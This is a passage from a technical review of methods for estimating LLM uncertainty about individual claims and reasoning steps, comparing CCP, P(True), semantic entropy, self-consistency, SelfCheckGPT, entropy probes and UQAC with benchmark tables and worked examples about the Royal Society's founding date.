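Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of famous people, using seven models and 100 prompts each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. For the English texts, they labeled claims with FActScore, a fact-checking tool that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has ChatGPT decide whether they support a claim. Between 71% and 89% of the claims had support, depending on the model.

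The comparison also included P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own statement being true. The program queries the model about each claim separately, which requires another run per claim. The table gives the AUROC for the English biographies.

| Measure | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Maximum probability | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
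| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

CCP came first for every model, by 0.04 to 0.07, but an AUROC of 0.66 still means it ranks about one pair in three incorrectly. The reported margins of error are 0.02 to 0.08, so some of the gaps are uncertain. GPT-3.5-turbo's interface returned only five alternatives per position, which may partly explain its low scores.

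Human annotators provided all the labels for Chinese, Arabic and Russian. CCP scored between 0.56 and 0.68, again the highest in each comparison, though by only 0.01 for Yi 6B in Chinese and for GPT-4 in Arabic.

Human annotators also checked 100 of Vicuna's English claims, and FActScore agreed with the annotators on 77% of them. Against the human labels, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, FActScore 0.72, and the other uncertainty measures 0.65 to 0.69. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can compete with a tool that consults Wikipedia. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 100 claims, only about 30 of them false. The comparison also favours CCP, because FActScore gives only a yes or no for each claim, and a score that ranks claims more finely can reach a higher AUROC.

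### Later tests of CCP

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, repeated the biography test with GPT-4 in place of FActScore for the labels. Some of the researchers had also worked on CCP, so this was not a fully independent test. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 98% of a sample of 97 English claims and on 89% of the samples in the other languages. The full test covered more than 10,000 claims and gave these AUROC values:

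| Measure | English, Mistral 7B | English, Jais 13B | Arabic, Jais 13B | Russian, Vikhr 7B | Chinese, Yi 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

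CCP performed best in every language except Chinese, where P(True) matched it. Perplexity and maximum entropy were no better than chance in Russian and Chinese. P(True) was weak in English and Arabic but came second in Russian. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the Chinese model better at assessing its own statements, though they did not test this.

CCP's lead is smaller on short answers to factual questions. Dentan and colleagues collected 20,751 labelled units from four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, in English, French, Spanish and German. CCP reached an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.737 for token entropy and 0.732 for the probability of the chosen token. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the benchmark kept an answer only if two labelling models agreed on every unit in it. That filter removed about 39% of the units, many of them probably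 ambiguous.

Estimates of how much computation CCP adds differ widely. Fadeeva and colleagues report that CCP with the larger inference model adds 8% to the time needed to generate the biographies, not counting splitting and matching. Dentan and colleagues measured a 124% increase for their adapted version, compared with 0.3% for entropy.

### Trained heads and cheaper scores

Methods trained on labelled errors have since outperformed CCP, which needs no such training. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces an uncertainty head, a small network of about 10 million parameters attached to a language model whose own weights stay unchanged. For each token, the head receives the log-probabilities of the top candidates and the model's attention weights, which describe how strongly the model draws on each of the preceding few tokens. A marker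 identifies the tokens that belong to the claim. The head averages its results over those tokens and outputs a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the claim is to be false.

The training data came from biographies written by the language model. GPT-4o split the text into claims and labelled them. Labelling the largest set, which had 3,300 prompts, cost about $100. Shelmanov and colleagues then tested the head on new biographies and on seven other topics, with 100 prompts for each.

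The table reports PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, for Mistral 7B. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the method flags. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of false claims in the data, which the table includes as a baseline.

| Topic | Random ranking | Mean token entropy | CCP | Uncertainty head |
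|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The head beat CCP on all eight topics, even though it was trained only on biographies. CCP's advantage over mean entropy disappeared for inventions and books. A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained on English biographies, also beat CCP in Russian, Chinese and German. Part of the head's lead could come from the labels, since GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test claims and the head may have learned GPT-4o's labelling patterns. The topics were also similar in form, as all of them used questions about famous people, places or works. *Gaokerena* (2026)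 has since adapted the approach to Persian medical models.

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, try to reduce the computation CCP's sorting requires. They sort the language model's whole vocabulary into clusters in advance, using the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) instead of an inference model. At each position, the program adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are in the chosen token's cluster or that match the beginning of the text that follows, so "tele" counts towards "television". The score is the product of these sums.

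On short factual questions, this method raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.06 over plain probabilities across six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its extra running time was on average 98% lower than CCP's. But Cao and colleagues scored whole answers, not claims inside longer texts, and their method removes only doubt about wording. In the Royal Society slot, "November" and "London" would still lower the score, because the formula doesn't divide by the probability of the claim type. If the clustering placed all years together, it would add the probability of "1662" to that of "1660" and give 0.70, even though the two years are different answers.

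Sampling is the other main alternative. Vashurin and colleagues argued that it could not score single claims, because the sampled texts may diverge and leave some claims out. A later comparison, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), scored each claim by simply checking whether each sampled response supports it. This generally worked as well as or better than more complex sampling methods.

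### Setting the threshold

To decide which claims in a ranking to flag, someone has to choose a threshold, using labelled claims kept out of the final test, and accept that it will flag some correct claims and miss some incorrect ones. On the benchmark by Dentan and colleagues, a CCP threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the correct units catches 48% of the incorrect ones. If at least 80% of the flagged units have to be incorrect, CCP catches 23.5% of the errors.

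Conformal prediction uses labelled data to choose a threshold so that the results meet a target rate on average. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to CCP, which had the highest PR-AUC of the claim scores compared in the study. Scores can be distributed very differently across topics, as they were for inventions and landmarks in that study, so a single threshold can meet the overall target while being too lenient for one topic and too strict for another. The study therefore adapts the threshold to the input.

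A threshold also does not turn a score into a probability of truth. Fadeeva and colleagues did not test the calibration of CCP, so we can't assume that 71% of claims with a score of 0.71 are true. Vashurin and colleagues use labelled examples to fit a curve that maps each raw score to the quality observed at that level. The curve never reverses the order of two scores. They tested this conversion on whole answers, and applying it to single claims would require labelled claims.

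### From biographies to reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from biographies, encyclopedic topics and short factual questions, where a claim is often a name, date or number that can be confirmed on Wikipedia. Other text is harder to divide into single claims. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) label only whole responses in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that includes reasoning and code, because they found smaller units difficult to define consistently across tasks.

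CCP's results on whole solutions are mixed. Vashurin and colleagues found it to be the best measure for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found it uninformative on longer scientific answers. Neither result shows how well CCP would identify the one false step in a solution.

CCP is conditional on the text so far, including any mistakes in it, which creates a problem for reasoning that rarely arises with separate biographical facts. After the wrong founding date of 1662, the model may assign little probability to any alternative to the false result "41 years", so the CCP of that result would be close to 1.

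## What does agreement across sampled answers measure?

For a single claim, agreement is the share of sampled answers that support it. Entropy, the logit margin and CCP each score a single text, and they score each token given the earlier ones, including any mistakes. Sampling instead generates each answer afresh from the question. If one answer dates the Royal Society to 1662, others may still date it to 1660, and the disagreement reveals uncertainty that the later tokens of the first answer no longer show. Agreement requires only the text of the answers, so it also works with models whose providers withhold log-probabilities.

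### From a vote to a confidence score

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed self-consistency as a way to get more correct answers. The method samples several chains of thought and takes a vote over their final answers. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B ignored the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, through different reasoning steps.

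Self-consistency relies on the assumption that correct chains of reasoning tend to end in the same answer, while incorrect ones end in different answers. Choosing the most common answer from 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Those figures are dated, but the procedure is still in use.

For a question $q$, the vote estimates how often the model gives answer $a$ across all the chains $r$ it might write:

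$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\,p(a \mid r, q)$$

The token probability of an answer at the end of one chain is $p(a \mid r, q)$, the probability of the answer $a$ given the question $q$ and that chain $r$. Agreement across sampled answers averages over chains, which may contain different dates.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the average token probability of its chain. This gave 74.1%, almost the same as the simple vote, because the weights were nearly equal. The average token probability hardly distinguished correct chains from wrong ones.

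On GSM8K, the share of samples that matched the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. This agreement score applies to the final answer, not to the reasoning steps. In one of their examples, two reasoning chains correctly answer that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but one of them supports this with two population figures that are not exactly right.

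### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters. Free-form answers can differ in wording and still agree, so a program has to decide which ones match. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, do this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
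2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, according to a natural language inference model or a general language model.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups instead of over tokens or exact wordings.

With $P(C_i)$ for the probability of group $i$, semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

The standard version adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. It averages log-probabilities over tokens so that long answers do not get less weight, though Farquhar and colleagues say this step has little theoretical justification. The discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs no token probabilities, and it performed about as well.

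Suppose a model answers "When was the Royal Society founded?" ten times. Seven answers mean 1660 and three mean 1662, in various wordings. Agreement is 0.7, and the discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 0.61 \text{ nats}$$

If seven of ten sampled answers are 1660 and three are 1662, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. This is close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups, even though one answer has a clear majority. Swapping the counts would give the same entropy, because semantic entropy measures the spread of answers and does not indicate which one to prefer.

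The result depends on the grouping. Suppose two of the seven answers are "28 November 1660", which implies "1660" but not the reverse. A check that requires implication in both directions then produces groups of five, two and three. Agreement falls to 0.5 and the entropy rises to 1.03 nats, although the model's uncertainty about the year has not changed. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar error for a question about the launch of a television service, where the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful.

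### How much ten samples can show

An agreement of 0.7 estimates how often the model would answer "1660" if it were sampled without limit. With only ten samples, the estimate is imprecise. The table gives 95% intervals from the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions. It also gives the semantic entropy if every other answer is 1662.

| Samples that say 1660 | Agreement | 95% interval | Semantic entropy (nats) |
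|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 28 of 40 | 0.7 | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.61 |

If the true frequency is 0.7, a batch of ten samples contains exactly seven matching answers only about 27% of the time. It contains five or fewer about 15% of the time, and nine or more about as often. Two claims that score 0.7 and 0.9 could therefore rank in the opposite order in a second run. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 320 samples.

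Small batches also miss rare answers, so the discrete entropy tends to be too low. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time is missing from about 60% of ten-sample batches.

Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. If the choice between the two years depends on a single token, a frequency of 0.70 at a temperature of 1 becomes 0.84 at 0.5. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1. An agreement of 0.7 would therefore not mean the same thing in both studies.

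### Results on whole answers

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that sampling again may produce a different answer. They tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic. For each question, the researchers judged one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and calculated the entropy from ten more sampled at a temperature of 1.

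Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and collection. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.691, P(True) averaged 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity averaged 0.687. The wrong answers included mistakes that a model makes consistently, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

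Semantic entropy scored lower in a more recent test. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, applied it to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three of the same five collections, and the AUROC ranged from 0.657 to 0.778 before any additional training. The studies used different models, sampling settings and methods of labelling answers, so the lower scores do not show that newer models are harder to check.

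Semantic entropy is not the only way to summarise the spread of answers. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, a paper from the AAAI 2025 conference, compared three scores:

- **Agreement:** the share of samples that give the most common answer.
- **Lead:** that share minus the share of the second most common answer.
- **Entropy score:** 1 minus the entropy over the answers, after dividing the entropy by its maximum for the number of different answers.

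These scores correspond to the maximum probability, the margin and the entropy of a token position, but apply to answers. Two invented sets of ten samples illustrate a side effect of the division in the entropy score.

| Samples per answer | Agreement | Lead | Entropy (nats) | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 7, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

When the three dissenting samples all differ from one another, the plain entropy indicates more doubt, but the entropy score indicates less. Studies that define entropy differently can therefore rank the same two questions in opposite orders.

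Lyu and colleagues sampled 40 answers per question from eleven models on nine sets of reasoning problems. They measured the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The table shows five of the models, with the best competing method for each.

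| Model | Agreement | Lead | Entropy score | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 (P(True)) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 (stated confidence) |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 (stated confidence) |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 (token probability) |
| Olmo 7B, after human-feedback training | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 (token probability) |

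The sampling scores beat the alternatives for every model in the table, but for Olmo they did slightly worse than a constant confidence of 0.5. The open models' sampling scores were also compared with a weak alternative, the average token probability of the whole output. The Brier score depends on a model's accuracy as well as its calibration, so GPT-4's advantage over the others may partly reflect its accuracy. These are old models, and the ranking of the three scores varied between them.

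When the experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, most of the improvement came from the first three to five samples, and the Brier score usually levelled off after 15 to 20.

### Three ways to apply agreement to one claim

A claim inside a longer text has no sampled answers of its own, so a program has to generate text to compare it with. Methods for doing this differ in how much of the original text they keep fixed.

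*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples more responses to the original prompt and checks whether each one supports a given sentence. One version asks a language model and records 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 for anything else. The average across the responses is the sentence's inconsistency score. Other versions use a natural language inference model, text similarity, multiple-choice questions or simple word statistics.

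Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, with 20 further samples for each passage. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. GPT-3's own token probabilities had a PR-AUC of 0.83 for finding the inaccurate sentences, compared with 0.73 for a random ranking, and the researchers report considerably higher values for their sampling approach. But a sentence can contain both a true and a false claim, and *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

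Some sampled texts may not mention the claim. Suppose that six of ten texts about the Royal Society date it to 1660, one dates it to 1662 and three give no date. The share that supports 1660 is 0.6, and the share that does not contradict it is 0.9. Ignoring the three silent texts gives 6/7, or 0.86. Counting silence against a claim lowers the score of details that the model can give correctly but seldom mentions, while counting it in favour raises the score of obscure inventions that no other sample contradicts.

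*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) extends the count of supporting texts. Its method collects the claims from all the samples and links each claim to every text that implies it. A claim's number of links is its ordinary support count, but the network also allows other measures. Closeness centrality, for example, gives a higher score to a claim that is only a few links away from the other claims and texts. A claim could therefore score higher when the texts that contain it also contain many widely shared claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, such measures and other complex methods did no better than a simple support check.

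Farquhar and colleagues developed a method for biographies that turns each claim into questions. A language model splits the biography into claims and writes six questions for each, such as "When was the Royal Society founded?" The model that wrote the biography receives each question with the text that precedes the claim and gives three short answers. For each question, the method computes the semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim, then averages the six values.

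The test used 150 claims, 45 of them false, from biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with little coverage online. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The sample was small. Farquhar and colleagues identify badly targeted questions as the main source of errors.

Entropy also doesn't show whether the new answers support the claim. If the claim says 1662 and all three new answers say 1660, the entropy is 0.56 nats. It is also 0.56 nats if the claim says 1660, two of the new answers agree and one says 1662. Counting the new answers that match the claim would separate the two cases, since none of the three match in the first and two match in the second.

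One method is to keep the text up to just before the claim and have the model continue it many times. After "The Royal Society was founded in", about half the continuations would begin with "1660", and others with "November" or "London". Farquhar and colleagues rejected this method for biographies because one continuation might describe a person's family and another their profession. That difference reflects doubt only about which claim to make.

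The table summarises what each method keeps fixed and what can affect the score apart from doubt about the content.

| Method | What stays fixed | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with other full texts | The original prompt | Whether the other texts mention the subject |
| Turn the claim into a question | The preceding text, in the version by Farquhar and colleagues, and a new question | Whether the question targets the claim |
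| Continue from just before the claim | The prompt and all the preceding text | Which fact the model mentions next |

If sampled continuations all keep the same preceding text, they can agree because they share a mistake in it. For example, if a chain has already dated the founding to 1662, most continuations will probably agree on "41 years", though a fresh set of full chains could still reach 43.

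### Cost and semantic entropy probes

When claims are checked against other full texts, the same sampled texts can be reused for every claim, but each claim must be compared with each text. The GPT-3 passages had about eight sentences each, so checking every sentence against 20 samples takes about 160 comparisons per passage. The question method generates new answers for each claim. With six questions per claim and three answers per question, the 150 biographical claims required 2,700 answers, or about 129 per biography.

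Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that semantic entropy multiplies the computation needed for generation by five to ten, even for a single short answer. To reduce this, they propose estimating the entropy from a single run of the model with a semantic entropy probe. The probe is a simple linear classifier whose inputs are the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally for each token.

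To train the probe, Kossen and colleagues sample ten answers to each training question, compute their semantic entropy and label it high or low. The probe learns to predict that label from the hidden state at the last token of either the question or an answer. Training doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. A probe that uses the last token of the question can estimate the entropy before the model has generated any of its answer.

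In tests on four question collections with open models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, the probes trained to predict entropy generalized better to new collections than probes trained directly on correct and incorrect answers, but they were less accurate than full sampling. They also share the weaknesses of entropy as a measure. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is low, and the probe is trained to predict that low value.

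### Frequency and correctness

Han and colleagues left self-consistency out of their comparison of confidence measures because, they argue, it estimates how likely the model is to give an answer, not how likely that answer is to be correct. Their example is a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1" in eight of ten samples. Agreement is 0.8, but the answer is wrong. Taking a thousand samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers "3".

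The two probabilities are different, but the example does not show that agreement is a poor predictor. Even when a method is perfectly calibrated, one in five of the answers it scores at 0.8 is wrong. The relevant test is what fraction of answers with 80% agreement are correct. The correlation on GSM8K, the Brier scores and the AUROC values reported above show that, across many questions, the answers models give more consistently are more often correct.

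Han and colleagues also excluded self-consistency because repeated sampling would make the comparison unfair, yet they included semantic entropy, which normally requires repeated sampling too. Semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 across three open models and six question collections. Their own method scored 0.01 to 0.14 higher in all 18 combinations of model and collection. It trains the model to predict how many of 30 samples match the known correct answer, so it learns from correct answers, which agreement does not use.

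Agreement helps identify wrong answers only when they differ from sample to sample, and sometimes they do not. Li and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Llama-3-8B on Wikipedia questions. For about 12% of the wrong answers, all ten responses were identical, so no summary of those samples can reveal the error.

Training the models to vary their wording raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for all three models on all three collections. The largest increase was for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, from 0.732 to 0.839, though ordinary fine-tuning without the extra variety had already raised it to 0.803. The usefulness of agreement therefore depends partly on how varied a model's output is, which training can change.

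## What changes when the claim is a step in a reasoning chain?

A step in a reasoning chain usually builds on earlier steps, and the model's probability for it is conditional on those steps. In the Royal Society example, the model is therefore as certain of "41" after the wrong founding date as it is of "43" after the right one. The table shows both chains. The scores for the founding date are CCP values calculated from the earlier invented probabilities, and the other scores are also invented.

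| Founding date | Election date | Difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1660: 0.71 | 1703: 0.95 | 43 years: 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 1662: 0.29 | 1703: 0.95 | 41 years: 0.99 | 0.27 |

The difference scores 0.99 in both chains, even though one of them is wrong. Only the founding date's score reflects the model's uncertainty.

In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much conditioning on the earlier steps inflates the probability of a final answer. They tested nine open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The average probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.49. When half the answers are wrong, an error that large means the models gave nearly all their answers, right or wrong, a probability close to 1. The small differences between these probabilities still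 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61.

### Multiplying the scores of the steps

The product in the last column keeps the doubt from the earlier steps. Its meaning depends on what the individual scores are. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier steps are right, the chain rule of probability applies:

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)$$

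The product is then the probability that all three claims are true, even if they are not independent. But CCP measures how likely the model is to write a given meaning, so 0.67 is a probability of truth only if the scores are calibrated.

Multiplying probabilities of truth estimated separately for each claim is a different calculation. It assumes the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another. The subtraction violates this assumption because a wrong founding date almost always makes the difference wrong too. The probability that the stated difference is true, taken by itself, is about 0.67. Multiplying this by the scores of the two dates gives 0.71 × 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.45, which counts the doubt about the dates twice.

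Claims that do not build on each other can still be wrong together, for example if a model learned both dates from the same unreliable text. This makes little difference for two dates, because the probability that both are right must lie between 0.66 and 0.71, and assuming independence gives 0.67. The difference can be much larger in a long chain. For 20 claims that are each true with a probability of 0.95, assuming independence gives 0.36 for the whole chain, but the actual probability could be as high as 0.95 if the errors always occur together, or as low as zero if no two errors ever occur together.

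### Scoring a single step

A program has to split the reasoning into steps before it can score them. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) splits the text at markers such as "Step 2:" or, if there are none, at blank lines or sentences. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) splits it at line breaks. Such a step can contain several claims but gets only one score. For example, "The Society was founded in 1660 and Newton was elected in 1703, so 43 years passed" would be one step with three claims.

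Researchers have combined the token scores within a step in several ways:

- **Average over all tokens.** Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, average the self-certainty of every token in a step.
- **Average over mathematical tokens.** Lee and colleagues use only the tokens in mathematical expressions when the task is mathematical, and all tokens otherwise. Their token score is the top logit itself, not its lead over the second. Adding a constant to every logit would raise this score without changing any probability.
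- **Worst token.** Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, take the highest entropy among the computed numbers, which they define as numbers that do not appear in the question. They apply this to a whole chain, but the same rule can score one step.
- **Windows.** Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GUT*, a preprint, average the token scores within a short window that slides along the step. They then average the highest, the first or the last few windows.

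An invented step shows how much the rule matters: "So Newton became president 1703 − 1660 = 43 years after the Society was founded." The step has 16 tokens, including the full stop. In one version, the entropy is 1.00 nats at the opening word "So", 1.22 nats at the result "43" and 0.05 nats at every other token. The other version is the same except that the entropy at "43" is also 0.05 nats, which leaves "So" as the only uncertain token.

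| Rule, applied to entropy | "So" and "43" doubtful | Only "So" doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Average over the five mathematical tokens | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Highest entropy of a computed number | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Highest four-token window | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| First four-token window | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Last four-token window | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two rules that use only mathematical content separate the versions clearly. The highest window barely separates them, because much of its entropy can come from a connecting word, where it is harmless. The rule for computed numbers cannot distinguish a calculated number from a recalled one such as 1703, and it skips any result that equals a number in the question.

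The four studies use these scores to steer or train models, or to score whole questions, so their results do not show how well each rule detects a false step. Wang and Zhang, for example, use theirs as a training reward. A chain with a correct final answer receives a bonus proportional to $e^{-H_{\max}}$, where $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy, and a chain with a wrong answer receives a penalty of the same form. They aim to stop confident errors in intermediate calculations from spreading through the later steps. But the final answer determines the sign of the reward, so a chain that reaches 43 from two wrong dates would be rewarded for being confident about them.

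Legrand and colleagues sample two to eight candidates for each reasoning step and keep the one with the highest self-certainty. In several comparisons on competition mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, this matched or beat a majority vote that used a similar number of tokens. Chains with correct final answers also had higher average self-certainty than the others, but both results concern the final answers, not the individual steps.

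### Tracing an answer back to its sources

A score for the last step could include the earlier doubt if it also covered the tokens that the step depends on. Li, Qiang and colleagues designed UQAC (uncertainty quantification with attention chain) to find those tokens. It uses the model's attention weights and works backwards from the answer:

1. For the answer tokens, the program looks up how strongly the model drew on each earlier token. It reduces the weights of the ten nearest tokens, which models tend to overemphasise, and uses only the 16 attention heads whose weights are most concentrated. An attention head is one of many parallel units that each compute their own weights.
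2. It selects up to three earlier tokens with the highest total weight, then repeats the search from those tokens until it finds no new ones in the reasoning.
3. From all the tokens it has collected, it keeps at most ten, choosing those whose output vectors are most similar to the vectors of the answer tokens.
4. It multiplies the probabilities of these tokens and the answer tokens. It then replaces one reasoning token at a time with each alternative whose probability exceeds 0.01, recalculates the product and adds up the results.

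In the Royal Society chain, the search should lead from "43" to "1703" and "1660". UQAC uses raw token probabilities, so the product would be 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.47. Replacing "1660" with "1662" adds almost nothing to the score, because the model rarely outputs 43 after 1662 and 1703. The score is much lower than the 0.99 for the answer alone, but it still includes some uncertainty about wording.

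The table compares UQAC with other scores for the final answer. The values are averages over the nine models on GSM8K, the harder MATH problems and BBH (a mixed set of reasoning tasks).

| Score | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE | MATH AUROC | MATH ECE | BBH AUROC | BBH ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of answer tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Product over the whole response | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
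| Sum of all token entropies | 0.67 | – | 0.79 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| UQAC | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

UQAC reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) considerably, but it ranked answers no better than the probabilities of the answer tokens alone on GSM8K, and worse on MATH. The lower ECE is also hard to interpret because half the answers were wrong by design, so a constant score of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero. UQAC multiplies additional probabilities into the score, which moves it down from 1, and this could account for part of the improvement.

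The whole-response product and the summed entropy both depend on length, and they ranked answers well on GSM8K and MATH partly because wrong answers tended to be longer. They lost this advantage on BBH, where right and wrong answers were closer in length. Agreement had the best AUROC on MATH and BBH, but its published values for the two benchmarks are identical, including the margin of error, which may be a copying mistake.

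The experiment scored only final answers. In principle the same search could start from an intermediate result.

### How uncertainty changes from step to step

Another approach tracks uncertainty as a chain grows. Zhao's March 2026 preprint does this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems. The model wrote one chain per problem, and at each step Zhao calculated one quantity from the step's token probabilities and another from sampled continuations.

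For the token-based score, Zhao averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in a step and converted the average $\bar\ell$ to a confidence value:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar\ell + 1.5)}}$$

Zhao compared this score at every step with the correctness of the final answer, because the data had no labels for the steps. The score's ECE rose from 0.186 at step 0, the first step, to 0.312 at step 7, and Zhao concludes that calibration gets worse as the reasoning proceeds. Zhao acknowledges that the result does not directly show whether the score matches the truth of the step itself.

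The conversion also makes the confidence score nearly constant. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the score cannot exceed 0.818, and at step 0 all 300 values lay between 0.802 and 0.818. The ECE is then little more than the gap between this nearly fixed score and the accuracy of the chains, which at step 0 was 63%, about 0.19 lower.

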